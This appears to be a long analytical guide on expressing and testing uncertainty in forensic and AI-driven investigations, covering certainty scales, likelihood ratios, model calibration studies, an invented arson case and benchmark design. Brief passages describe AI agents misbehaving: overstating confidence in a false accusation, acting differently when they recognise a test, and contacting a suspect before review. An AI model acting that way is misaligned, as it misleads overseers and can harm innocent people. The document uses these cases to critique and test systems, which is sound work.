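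In another of Casey's examples, an examiner stated as a certainty that a user had backdated a computer on a particular day. Windows sometimes saves new content with an older file's dates, and there was no trace of anyone deliberately changing the dates. A form with a required field for the best alternative explanation might have prompted the examiner to look for one.

### Rating the record

Forensic scientists and intelligence agencies have developed several schemes for stating uncertainty. Casey's is the simplest. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, proposed seven levels:

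| Level | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Erroneous or incorrect | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | Highly questionable, for example because of missing log entries |
| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | One source with no protection against tampering |
| C3 | Possible | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or with unexplained inconsistencies |
| C4 | Probable | Protected against tampering, or several independent sources agree |
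| C5 | Almost certain | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties |
| C6 | Certain | Tamper-proof and unquestionable; Casey knew of no such digital source |

Casey chose levels because investigators usually could not combine all the sources of uncertainty into one number. In one log of a break-in, the time might have been in GMT or local time, the clock might have been wrong, and the intruder might have connected through another computer or written the log entry himself.

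Casey also showed how easily a calculation can mislead. Measurements of 355 university computers suggested that a clock had a 95 per cent chance of being within 13.1 hours of the true time. But that was after leaving out five inconvenient clocks, four of them more than six years slow, and Casey called the result "highly suspect". (The graph of the same data is marked in minutes, so even the unit is in doubt.)

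Casey applies the scale to a 1995 murder case in which the suspect's alibi depended on when somebody had last configured a network device at his workplace. The device took its time from a Macintosh that the suspect controlled and that investigators had not collected. Casey rates the recorded time C2 because it showed no sign of forgery but would have been easy to forge. Nobody could confirm the alibi, and the suspect was convicted. The low rating means that investigators no longer had the evidence to test the alibi, not that it was false.

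The main objection to the scale is that readers may apply its labels to conclusions. Casey warns that the levels describe only data, because people can draw a false conclusion from reliable data. Lind's login might earn C5 if the server and her broadband provider both had well-protected records of it, but "almost certain" would sound like a verdict on Lind. Casey's own examples blur the distinction. The C4 example, that an attack on a website "probably originated from a given apartment", is a conclusion.

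In the 2025 version, examiners rate the evidence in light of each hypothesis. This is an improvement, since the login is at least as consistent with Lind's backup program logging in as with Lind doing so. But each level still combines how hard a record is to forge with how well it fits the hypothesis, and a report should state the two separately.

### Weighing it against an alternative

Likelihood ratios deal with the second question directly. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, or ENFSI, recommended them in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. Examiners may give the number or use words from a scale such as this one:

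| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first claim over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute's examiners have worked this way since 2010 and usually report in words.

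Readers can take these phrases as weaker or stronger than intended. "Weak support" for a claim may sound like evidence against it, although it means that the findings are up to ten times more probable if the claim is true than if the alternative is true. ENFSI therefore wants examiners to name the alternative and add an explanation where a reader could be misled. "Strong support" may sound like proof, but if the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 100,000, a likelihood ratio of 5,000 raises its probability to only about 5 per cent. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests a standard paragraph telling readers that support for a claim doesn't mean the claim is more likely than not. This is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence on how well jurors understand any of these formats.

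Software may misread the words too. An AI agent that finds "strong support" in a laboratory report might convert it to a ratio of 5,000 and multiply that by other ratios. The regulator rules out converting words to numbers, because the words may never have been based on a calculation.

A more basic objection is that the numbers are often invented. Nobody has counted how often a backup program produces a login like Lind's. Horsman argues in *Digital Evidence Certainty Descriptors (DECDs)* (2020) that examiners of digital evidence should stop trying to quantify uncertainty and instead describe where it exists. Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply in *Digital evidence exceptionalism* (2020) that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something about a single event, so it doesn't require a table of past cases. They also object that Horsman's descriptors express opinions on whether a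 claim is true, and judging that requires more than the examiner's own evidence.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou are right that missing statistics don't rule out probabilistic reasoning. But a belief reported to two decimal places still looks like a measurement. The regulator's solution is to match the precision to the data:

- With enough good, relevant data, an expert gives the ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10.
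- With limited data that other experts can inspect, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times".
- With only personal experience, the expert uses words and states that other experts may disagree.

If an opinion draws on more than one kind of data, the least precise kind determines the format of the opinion. A language model that estimates a ratio without data would rank at the bottom of this list at best, because ENFSI accepts experience as a basis only if the expert can document it, and a model can't produce records of its past cases to support its estimate.

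ENFSI warns against choosing an alternative explanation because it gives a large likelihood ratio. "He has nothing to do with it" may give the largest ratio without being the most relevant alternative. ENFSI also advises examiners to write down what they would expect to find under each explanation before they look. If the results are already known, someone who hasn't seen them should do this. An automated system could give the task to a separate model that can see the case but not the search results.

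### Probability and confidence in sources

Detectives and intelligence analysts often need to know how likely a claim is given all the evidence, which a likelihood ratio alone doesn't show. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, governs such judgments in US intelligence agencies, though it doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information. It sets seven probability bands: "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent), "very unlikely" (5 to 20), "unlikely" (20 to 45), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55), "likely" (55 to 80), "very likely" (80 to 95) and "almost certain" (95 to 99).

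Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for the judgment, such as the quality of their sources, but not in the same sentence as the probability. The distinction is useful because two estimates of 50 per cent can rest on different evidence. An agent might have good evidence that exactly two people were using a computer, each equally likely to be responsible. Or it might have found almost nothing and chosen 50 per cent because it had no basis for a better estimate.

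ICD 203 also covers most of the six items above. It requires analysts to describe their sources and possible deception, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives, note gaps in their knowledge, and name developments that would change their judgment.

Confidence levels have confused people. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a critique written in 2019, says the directive never defined them. Agencies used different criteria, analysts seemed to default to "moderate", and senior readers struggled to tell confidence from probability. Confidence and probability also can't be entirely separate. The critique calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment. It offers four options: improve the guidance, make the levels more rigorous, replace them or do nothing.

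An automated investigator could state how far a missing record might move its estimate, instead of labelling its confidence. "70 per cent, but the router's log could lower this to 10 or raise it to 95" is more useful than "70 per cent, moderate confidence", because the reader learns which record to get. The 10 and the 95 also need a basis, and if the investigator has none, it should just name the missing log.

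### Whether a model's confidence means anything

A probability supplied by a model may start a useful discussion, but it is evidence only if the model's confidence tracks the quality of its reasoning. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends asking a chatbot for a probability and comparing it with the analysts' own. In the article's example, ChatGPT rated a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "Possible (30–50%)".

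*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. The main models were Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and VL-Calibration-4B, a version that other researchers had trained to state its confidence more accurately. Each model described a picture, reasoned about it, answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

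The researchers replaced one part of this work with something substantially different, then measured whether the confidence changed. The table shows how often it barely changed.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

They then hid growing portions of the work from the model before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three-quarters of the work, but rose again when they hid all of it. Finally, they found no consistent drop in a model's confidence after it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". In one case the ordinary model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

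When Yang and colleagues replaced the ordinary model's reasoning, its stated confidence changed in about four-fifths of cases. Their conclusion that stated confidence is largely independent of the reasoning shown is therefore a little too strong for that model. More worryingly, training for calibration made the model's confidence less responsive to these changes. A model that gets 70 per cent of a certain kind of question right can be perfectly calibrated by giving 70 per cent confidence every time, without checking its work. An investigator couldn't use that figure to identify which answers were wrong.

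These were small models, and the experiments with replaced text used mathematical questions, so the strongest current models may behave differently. Other evidence is mixed. Wen and Li found that names marked with high confidence were right far more often than the rest, but the models in Zhang and Wang's test reported high confidence in most of the false photo locations they accepted. Stated confidence can therefore help decide which results to check first, but it shouldn't replace the check. An agent's assurance that it has reviewed its own reasoning shouldn't count as a check either.

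### A record that others can check

If a model's confidence is unreliable, the reader needs a way to retrace its work. The Berkeley Protocol, which OHCHR published in final form in 2022, mainly contributes a way to do this, and it has no scale of certainty. Andrea Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the six phases of the protocol's investigation cycle: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Preservation comes before verification, so an investigator who later doubts a post still has a copy, even if the author has deleted the original.

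The protocol is meant to support investigations of war crimes and human rights violations, so it may not suit every user. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) credits it with codifying a method in a field where most handbooks teach tools, but calls for a separate protocol for journalists. A reporter with an hour to check a video can't build a file fit for an international court, but can still save the page and note what remains unverified. More importantly, an agent could complete all six phases and still draw the wrong conclusion, so following the protocol can't replace stating its uncertainty.

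When several AI agents share an investigation, each needs to know what the previous one was unsure of. A structured provenance label can record this in fixed fields attached to a claim, such as the source, its likely origin, whether the claim is an observation or an inference, and what nobody has checked. Free text tends to lose these details. In the LaunderBench tests, after a handoff between agents, a label reduced the number of weak claims accepted from 76 to three. Software can also reject a final report that turns an inference into an observation without citing new evidence.

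*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. It distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. If a rumour leads an agent to search for a certain man, the rumour belongs in the investigation log, but it doesn't support a claim that he is guilty. An agent may also copy a claim from a real document and cite it correctly, although the document doesn't justify the claim.

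They also want each record to show how it was produced and how well it is protected against changes.

The survey finds three gaps. Few systems keep detailed records of evidence and also use them for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and recovering from errors. None of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests the complete chain from source to final action. Few developers report protecting their logs so that tampering can be detected. The survey may have missed some systems because its works were found by following citations from 15 chosen ones. Still, an agency buying an AI investigator probably can't yet find a standard test of whether the investigator's evidence trail is complete.

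### A phone mast, a photograph and a name

In this invented case, somebody sets fire to a warehouse at 21:30 in a city of 400,000 people. An AI agent finds a reposted photo of a man beside a burning building, captioned "Novak, the one they sacked". The staff list shows that the warehouse dismissed a "P. Novak" in September. The agent finds a Peter Novak who lives two kilometres away, and police obtain his phone records, which show that his phone used a cell covering the warehouse at 21:24.

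The agent calculates that 7 per cent of residents live in that cell, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14. One resident in 10,000 is called P. Novak, so it gives the name a ratio of 10,000. It gives the photo a ratio of 40 because the man's build looks right. Multiplying these and starting from odds of 1 to 400,000 gives 14 to 1, and the agent writes:

> Peter Novak, a dismissed employee, was photographed at the warehouse as it burned. Phone data confirms he was there. Confidence: 93 per cent.

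| Trace | What it shows | Best alternative | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast record | His phone was somewhere in the cell at 21:24 | It was at his home, in the same cell | Which cells serve each place |
| Reposted photo | Somebody linked the name Novak to a picture of a fire | It shows another fire, or the caption is a guess | The original post, its author and the location |
| Name match | The warehouse dismissed a P. Novak | He is one of about 39 others in the city with that name | The dismissed man's date of birth |

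The ratio of 14 would apply if Novak might otherwise have been anywhere in the city. If he would otherwise have been at home, the ratio is close to 1. The figure of 40 is not based on any data. The figure of 10,000 assumes that the arsonist is called P. Novak, and the only evidence for that is a caption by an unknown author. Even if the caption is right, Peter Novak is one of about 40 people with that name, so without other evidence to distinguish them, the probability that he is the arsonist is 2.5 per cent.

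The three traces also don't corroborate one another. The caption led the agent to the name, and the name led it to a man whose phone would normally use that cell. A justified report would read:

> At 21:24 Peter Novak's phone was in an area that includes both the warehouse and his home, so the record does not help to decide between them. We do not know whether he is the man the warehouse dismissed, whether the photo shows this fire, or who wrote the caption. The evidence does not justify calling him a suspect. The next step is to ask the warehouse for the dismissed man's date of birth.

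If the date doesn't match, the staff list no longer connects him with the fire. If it does, he may have had a motive, but police would still need evidence that he was there, such as a phone connection through a cell that covers the warehouse but not his home.

### When to abstain

An agent should decline to weigh a piece of evidence if it can't name a reasonable alternative explanation or has no basis for comparing the two explanations. In such cases, ENFSI requires examiners to state that they are not assessing the value of the findings. An agent should also leave legal questions, such as whether someone acted dishonestly, to a court. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts facing such questions that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers".

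Staying silent also has drawbacks, and ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agent can follow both positions if it withholds a particular claim and still reports the rest. The agent in the Novak case declines to name a suspect but still tells police what to check next.

How sure an agent needs to be depends on what will happen next. Suppose that acting on a correct claim brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm H. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds:

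H / (H + B)

If asking for a date of birth does a hundredth as much harm as the good it might do, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so even Novak's 2.5 per cent is enough to justify asking. If searching an innocent person's home does nine times as much harm as a correct search does good, the threshold is 90 per cent. If a false public accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 99 per cent. These ratios are moral judgments, so the agency should set them before a case begins and not leave them to the agent.

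The formula works only if the probability is reliable. When the evidence supports only a range, such as 60 to 95 per cent, the agency should compare the lower end with the threshold before doing anything that could seriously harm someone. It should also consider how many people the system will affect, because a 95 per cent threshold for stopping benefit payments could still allow 1,000 mistakes among 20,000 families.

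Urgency can lower the threshold, because B includes the harm that quick action prevents. When a child's life is in danger, an uncertain address lookup may be enough for officers to knock on a door, but it wouldn't justify searching the house, seizing the family's devices or arresting anyone who lives there.

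## How to test an automated investigator

A test of an automated investigator should count false accusations, missed culprits and unanswered cases separately. Agencies considering such a system usually ask about its accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, but a useless system can be highly accurate. If 20 of 1,000 people committed a fraud, a program that never flags anyone is 98 per cent accurate. If every case in a test has a culprit and wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it.

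### Counting mistakes

Suppose another program flags 45 of the 1,000 people, 15 of them guilty and 30 innocent. It finds most of the fraudsters, but its accuracy is 96.5 per cent, lower than that of the program that never flags anyone.

| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation rate | Innocent people accused / innocent people checked | 30 / 980 = 3.1% |
| Precision | Guilty people accused / all people accused | 15 / 45 = 33% |
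| Recall | Guilty people accused / all guilty people | 15 / 20 = 75% |

Precision depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 people were guilty and the program's recall and false accusation rate stayed the same, its precision would rise to 86 per cent. A test with an unusually large share of guilty people will make a system look safer than it is.

Results can also vary widely from case to case. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and had it trace the rest of the laundered money. Averaged over the 24 cases, 81 per cent of the transfers it submitted were right (precision), and it found 60 per cent of those it was looking for (recall), but some cases were far from these averages. In a case labelled ATO, the agent found all 51 relevant transfers but submitted 333, so its precision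 was 15 per cent. In the theft from the exchange Bybit, its precision was 94 per cent, but it found only 1 per cent of the 199,518 relevant transfers.

The choice of what to count also matters. In the ATO case, fewer than 1 in 100 of the blockchain addresses in the agent's submission belonged to the known laundering network. An agency planning to freeze accounts would need that figure more than the 15 per cent.

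### Scoring confidence

For systems that attach a probability to each claim, the Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A perfect system scores 0, and one that assigns every claim a 50 per cent probability scores 0.25.

To calculate calibration error, testers group the claims by stated confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

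Two systems could each make 100 claims and get 72 right, but state their confidence differently. System A states 72 per cent confidence every time. System B states 90 per cent for 60 claims, of which 54 are right, and 45 per cent for the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but B has the better Brier score (0.153 against 0.202) because its confidence helps to pick out the false claims. If only 48 of B's 60 confident claims had been right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group would be 0.10 and B's calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

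Neither measure changes much when an investigator makes a rare but serious mistake. In a test of 1,000 claims, one false accusation made with 99 per cent confidence adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score, so testers should also list each confident mistake.

### Scoring abstention

When a system may decline to answer, testers need to know both the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. The error rate alone is easy to manipulate, since a system can bring it to zero by answering only one easy case.

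*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 150 puzzles of the kind used in forensic competitions and allowed them to skip any puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point, a skipped puzzle 0 and a wrong answer −2, so answering raised a model's expected score only if it was more than two-thirds likely to be right. GPT-4.1 skipped nothing and got 103 wrong. GPT-4o skipped 18 and got 86 wrong. GPT-4o had only one fewer correct answer than GPT-4.1, so it probably skipped puzzles it could not have solved. Even so, 65 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-4.1.

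Every model scored below zero, so a program that skipped all 150 puzzles would have beaten them. These models are old, but any scoring rule that deducts points for mistakes can favor a program that doesn't answer. An agency should therefore also set a minimum for recall.

### Discrimination and suspicion

A more suspicious system catches more culprits and accuses more innocent people, without being any better at telling them apart. Signal-detection theory separates the two with a measure called d-prime:

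d′ = z(share of culprits caught) − z(false accusation rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A system that can't tell guilty people from innocent ones has a d-prime of 0, no matter how often it accuses people.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services that investigates security alerts on cloud computers. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of 475 attacks but also mistook 85 of 319 harmless alerts (26.6 per cent) for attacks. These rates give a d-prime of 1.89 + 0.62, or about 2.5. If the same agent were cautious enough to raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless alerts, the bell-curve model predicts that it would catch about 57 per cent of attacks.

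Begimher and colleagues combine the two rates in a single score that weights catching attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms. Their agent scores 0.94, but an agent that caught every attack and wrongly flagged half of the harmless alerts would still score 0.91. This score may suit a security team, for which a false alarm mostly wastes time, but it would be a poor basis for choosing software that accuses people.

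Counting only correct detections can also favor investigators that are too suspicious. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, in which models look for attacks in chunks of computer logs. In one part of the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks and Gemini flagged 116.

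Each of the five attacks had its own log, split into three to seven chunks, and a model got credit for catching an attack if it flagged any chunk of that attack's log. Gemini flagged about 80 per cent of harmless chunks. A program that flagged chunks at random at that rate would catch all five attacks about 99 per cent of the time. At GPT-5's rate of 8 per cent, it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence of skill, while Gemini's is almost no evidence of it.

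### What a test without mistakes shows

If a system's false accusation rate is p, the chance that it makes no false accusations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A system that accuses nobody falsely in 100 trials may still have a false accusation rate as high as about 3 per cent. If an agency used it on 10,000 innocent people, it could falsely accuse about 300 of them. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 trials without a false accusation. A single false accusation in the 100 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 per cent.

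Testers can easily overstate n. If only 20 of 100 cases have no culprit to find, a perfect record on those 20 only limits the error rate on such cases to about 15 per cent. Near-copies of a case don't count as independent trials. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench are variations on 129 incident patterns. If an investigator tended to succeed or fail on all variations of a pattern together, a perfect score would support a limit closer to 3/129 (2.3 per cent) than to 3/794 (0.4 per cent).

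### Building the cases

The invented theft at the dental practice can serve as a test case. Suppose the testers decide that a receptionist, Tom Reed, stole the patient list using Mara Lind's password. They write the evidence to match and then change one thing at a time.

| Version | What the testers change | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Known truth | Nothing; door records, messages and logs point to Reed | Names Reed and cites the records |
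| Culprit absent | An unidentified outsider took the list, but the staff files are still there | Names nobody |
| Matched pair | The claim that Reed knew the password comes from a server record in one version and an anonymous post in the other | Gives the server record more weight |
| Misleading trace | The server's clock is an hour fast, or another Tom Reed once sold medical data | Notices the conflict or lowers its confidence |
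| Wrong input | The request gives the date as 19 March instead of 9 March | Reports that it found no theft on that date |
| Repeated run | Nothing | Reaches the same conclusion |

The test should include misleading traces for every kind of evidence the system will handle. Examples include default coordinates, an old photo with a new caption, a lookalike, five copies of one rumour and a planted file. Testers should score each kind separately, because a system that detects wrong clocks may still confuse people who share a name.

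Culprit-absent cases, in which a crime took place but the culprit is not in the file, test the danger to innocent people most directly. SIR-Bench and AuditBench both include harmless cases, and AuditBench has five built around false alarms from another detection program. But in a harmless case the system only has to recognise that there was no crime. Naming nobody is probably harder when a crime has clearly taken place and the file is full of people who could have done it. NIST's face tests are closer to culprit-absent cases, since they include searches for people who are not in the gallery.

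Testers can isolate the effect of provenance with matched pairs, which present the same statement under different source labels. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 450 tasks in which a model had to choose an agent's next action. They added a statement to the evidence and labelled it either as a trusted current record or as an untrusted outside note. Switching the label changed the model's choice in 5.4 per cent of pairs when the statement competed with the right action, and in 1.7 per cent when it supported the right action.

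The models therefore took some account of the source. But a competing statement from an untrusted source still weakened their preference for the right action about half as much as one from a trusted source, although the untrusted source should have had no influence under the rules. These were open-weight models handling tasks such as customer orders, so the size of the effect may be different in an investigation, but the method would transfer easily.

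The easiest way to test an automated investigator is to give it an input known to be wrong. Cybercheck returned the same result for two different dates, which anyone could have discovered by submitting a false date.

Testers can also vary how much irrelevant material surrounds the evidence. *DiagChain* (2026) presents attacks in clean, noisy and raw versions. An agent that solves the clean version but fails on the raw one can interpret the evidence but has trouble finding it.

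Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. Begimher and colleagues ran their test ten times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues ran each of their 24 cases once in the main test, so a second run might give quite different figures for a particular case. Repeated runs don't increase the sample size, though, and they won't expose a systematic fault.

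### Scoring the conclusion, the reasons and the actions

A system can reach the right conclusion by guessing, so testers should score its reasons separately. Yun and colleagues did this with the banking logs in which models had to work out which record a citation named. Scoring only correctness would have missed most of Sonnet's improvement when the researchers supplied the table linking labels to records. Its correct answers rose only from 46 to 49 out of 64, while the responses that the available evidence justified, including refusals to answer, rose from 26 to 49.

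Checking whether two models agreed would not have exposed the guesses, because without the table, Sonnet and a second model gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases properly, with or without the table, which is a reason to check whether a task needs a language model.

SIR-Bench also scores verdicts and findings separately. In the attack cases, the agent's verdict was nearly always right, but it reported only 41.9 per cent of the facts that security engineers expected it to discover for itself. The true share may be higher, because the scoring compared wording and could miss findings that the agent phrased differently. Even so, a detective given the right name but less than half of the evidence would have trouble checking the conclusion.

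To score an agent's actions, testers need a log kept by software outside the model. They can build a closed copy of part of the web with a fake police tip form and a fake email service, then record every attempt to use them, including attempts the software blocks. An agent that names the right person but emails that person before anyone has reviewed the evidence should fail the action part of the test.

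### What existing benchmarks measure

Palmieri and colleagues found no open, shared, standard benchmark for comparing AI systems in open-source intelligence. Digital forensics has several, but each covers only part of an investigation.

DFIR-Metric shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the type of task. GPT-4.1 answered about 93 per cent of the benchmark's 700 multiple-choice questions correctly but solved only 31 per cent of the puzzles. In a third part, nine models had to write programs to search disk images, and none solved more than five of about 500 tasks. Cherif and colleagues deliberately left the reporting stage, where an investigator puts a conclusion about somebody in writing, out of the benchmark.

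In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose a standard way to test models on forensic timelines, which list a computer's recorded events in order. Their method scores an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. They acknowledge that two sentences with the same meaning can get a low score. It is more dangerous for an investigation that a wrong answer can get a high score, since "Lind logged in at 02:14" and "Lind never logged in at 02:14" share almost every word.

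Their results also depended heavily on the help ChatGPT received. On one measure, it scored 0.077 out of 1 when it summarised a type of event unaided, and 0.999 when the researchers gave it a program to do the summarising. The higher score shows that ChatGPT could run the program, but it is not evidence that the model understood the timeline.

| Benchmark | Material | What it measures | What it leaves out |
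|---|---|---|---|
| DFIR-Metric, by Cherif and colleagues | 700 questions, 150 puzzles, about 500 disk searches | Correct, wrong and skipped answers; consistency | Reporting |
| Timeline method, by Studiawan and colleagues | One invented user, about 2,000 timeline entries | Shared wording | Meaning |
| AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues | 51 attack and harmless scenarios | Attacks caught, false alarms, explanations | Attempts to deceive the model |
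| SIR-Bench, by Begimher and colleagues | 794 replayed cloud alerts | Verdict, findings, use of tools | Who was behind the attack |
| AMLBench, by Fu and colleagues | 24 real incidents, 5.05 million transfers | Precision, recall, search process, cost | Incidents with no laundering; who owns the addresses |

None of the five mainly tests whether a system names the right person, so a high score on any of them is weak evidence that a police force could trust the system to do so.

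### Clean cases and uncertain answers

Testers know the truth about an invented case because they wrote it, but invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones. In the timeline test, the user installed a browser and looked up a hacking technique on a virtual machine set up for the purpose, whereas a real timeline can run to millions of entries from several people. Begimher and colleagues discarded about 15 per cent of their generated variations because the events were unrealistic or left too little evidence. Real crimes often leave too little evidence as well, and a test that excludes such cases can't show whether a system abstains when it should.

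It is hard to get a reliable answer key for real cases. Fu and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies that traced money from public reports and known addresses, so some of the agent's apparent mistakes may be transfers that those researchers missed. *DiagChain* warns that records with no link to an attack in its answer key are "not necessarily benign". A conviction doesn't prove what happened either, as Lisa Roberts's case in Oregon showed.

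Careful labelling has limits. When three outside annotators relabelled part of Liao and colleagues' data, their agreed labels matched 79 per cent of the originals. If 2 per cent of an answer key is wrong, nobody can use it to show that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent.

A model may also recognise the test. The incidents in AMLBench are public, and the agent received each case's identifier and dates, so it could have remembered something about where the money went. An agent might infer from an implausible email address or a nearly empty computer that no real person is involved, and not behave as it would in real work. Testers can make recognition less likely by changing names and places, keeping the cases unpublished and mixing them into the ordinary workload.

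Developers can also compromise a test by using its cases to improve the system. Anand and colleagues revised their instructions to the models after studying false alarms in some of the laboratory cases, so the scores on those cases partly reflect the revisions. An agency should keep one set of cases for improving a system and another for judging it.

### Checking a system in use

In a field audit, auditors check a random sample of a system's real results against evidence the system did not use. HMRC could have done this with payroll records before it stopped anyone's child benefit. The sample has to include results that nobody complained about. It also has to include cases in which the system accused no one, because otherwise the auditors won't find culprits it missed.

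Suppose a system accuses 10,000 people in a year, and complaints expose six of the accusations as false. Auditors then check a random 300 of the accusations and find that three are false. Their best estimate is that 1 per cent of all the accusations, or about 100, were false, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 290, compared with the six that an agency relying on complaints would have reported.

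An error register is a permanent record of confirmed mistakes and their causes. The annual reports of Britain's communications-data inspectors come close to one, but the United States has nothing similar for wrongful arrests after face searches.

A register should include the number of times the agency used the system, since a fall in errors may only mean that it ran fewer searches. It should also give the software version and how each mistake was found, because a mistake found by chance suggests that others remain undiscovered. The definition of an error also has to stay the same. It changed in Britain, so the figures for different years there can't be compared.

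### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Many agencies rely on a person to approve each result, despite the lack of research on how many errors reviewers catch.

The indirect evidence is not encouraging, because professional face examiners and security analysts often make mistakes. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced security analysts working under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. They would therefore wrongly accept the other 20 to 30 per cent of false alarms.

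If such analysts reviewed the SIR-Bench agent's verdicts and made mistakes independently of it, the share of harmless alerts mistaken for attacks would fall from 26.6 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. The share of attacks caught would also fall, from 97 per cent to between 83 and 87 per cent. But people and software may find the same harmless activity suspicious. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the review would achieve little, because at least 20 per cent of harmless alerts would still be mistaken for attacks.

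Reviewers also can't correct a mistake that depends on material they never open. Breitinger and colleagues argue that human review fails when a model processes evidence that the examiner doesn't read because there is too much of it.

An agency whose reviewers approve 99 per cent of reports can't tell from that figure alone whether the system is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking. It can test the reviewers by mixing reports it knows to be false into their work. If they approve 3 of 20 planted reports, they miss about 15 per cent of false reports, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from 3 to 38 per cent. A second group should judge the same cases without seeing the system's answer. If that group makes fewer false accusations, the answer is probably misleading the first group.
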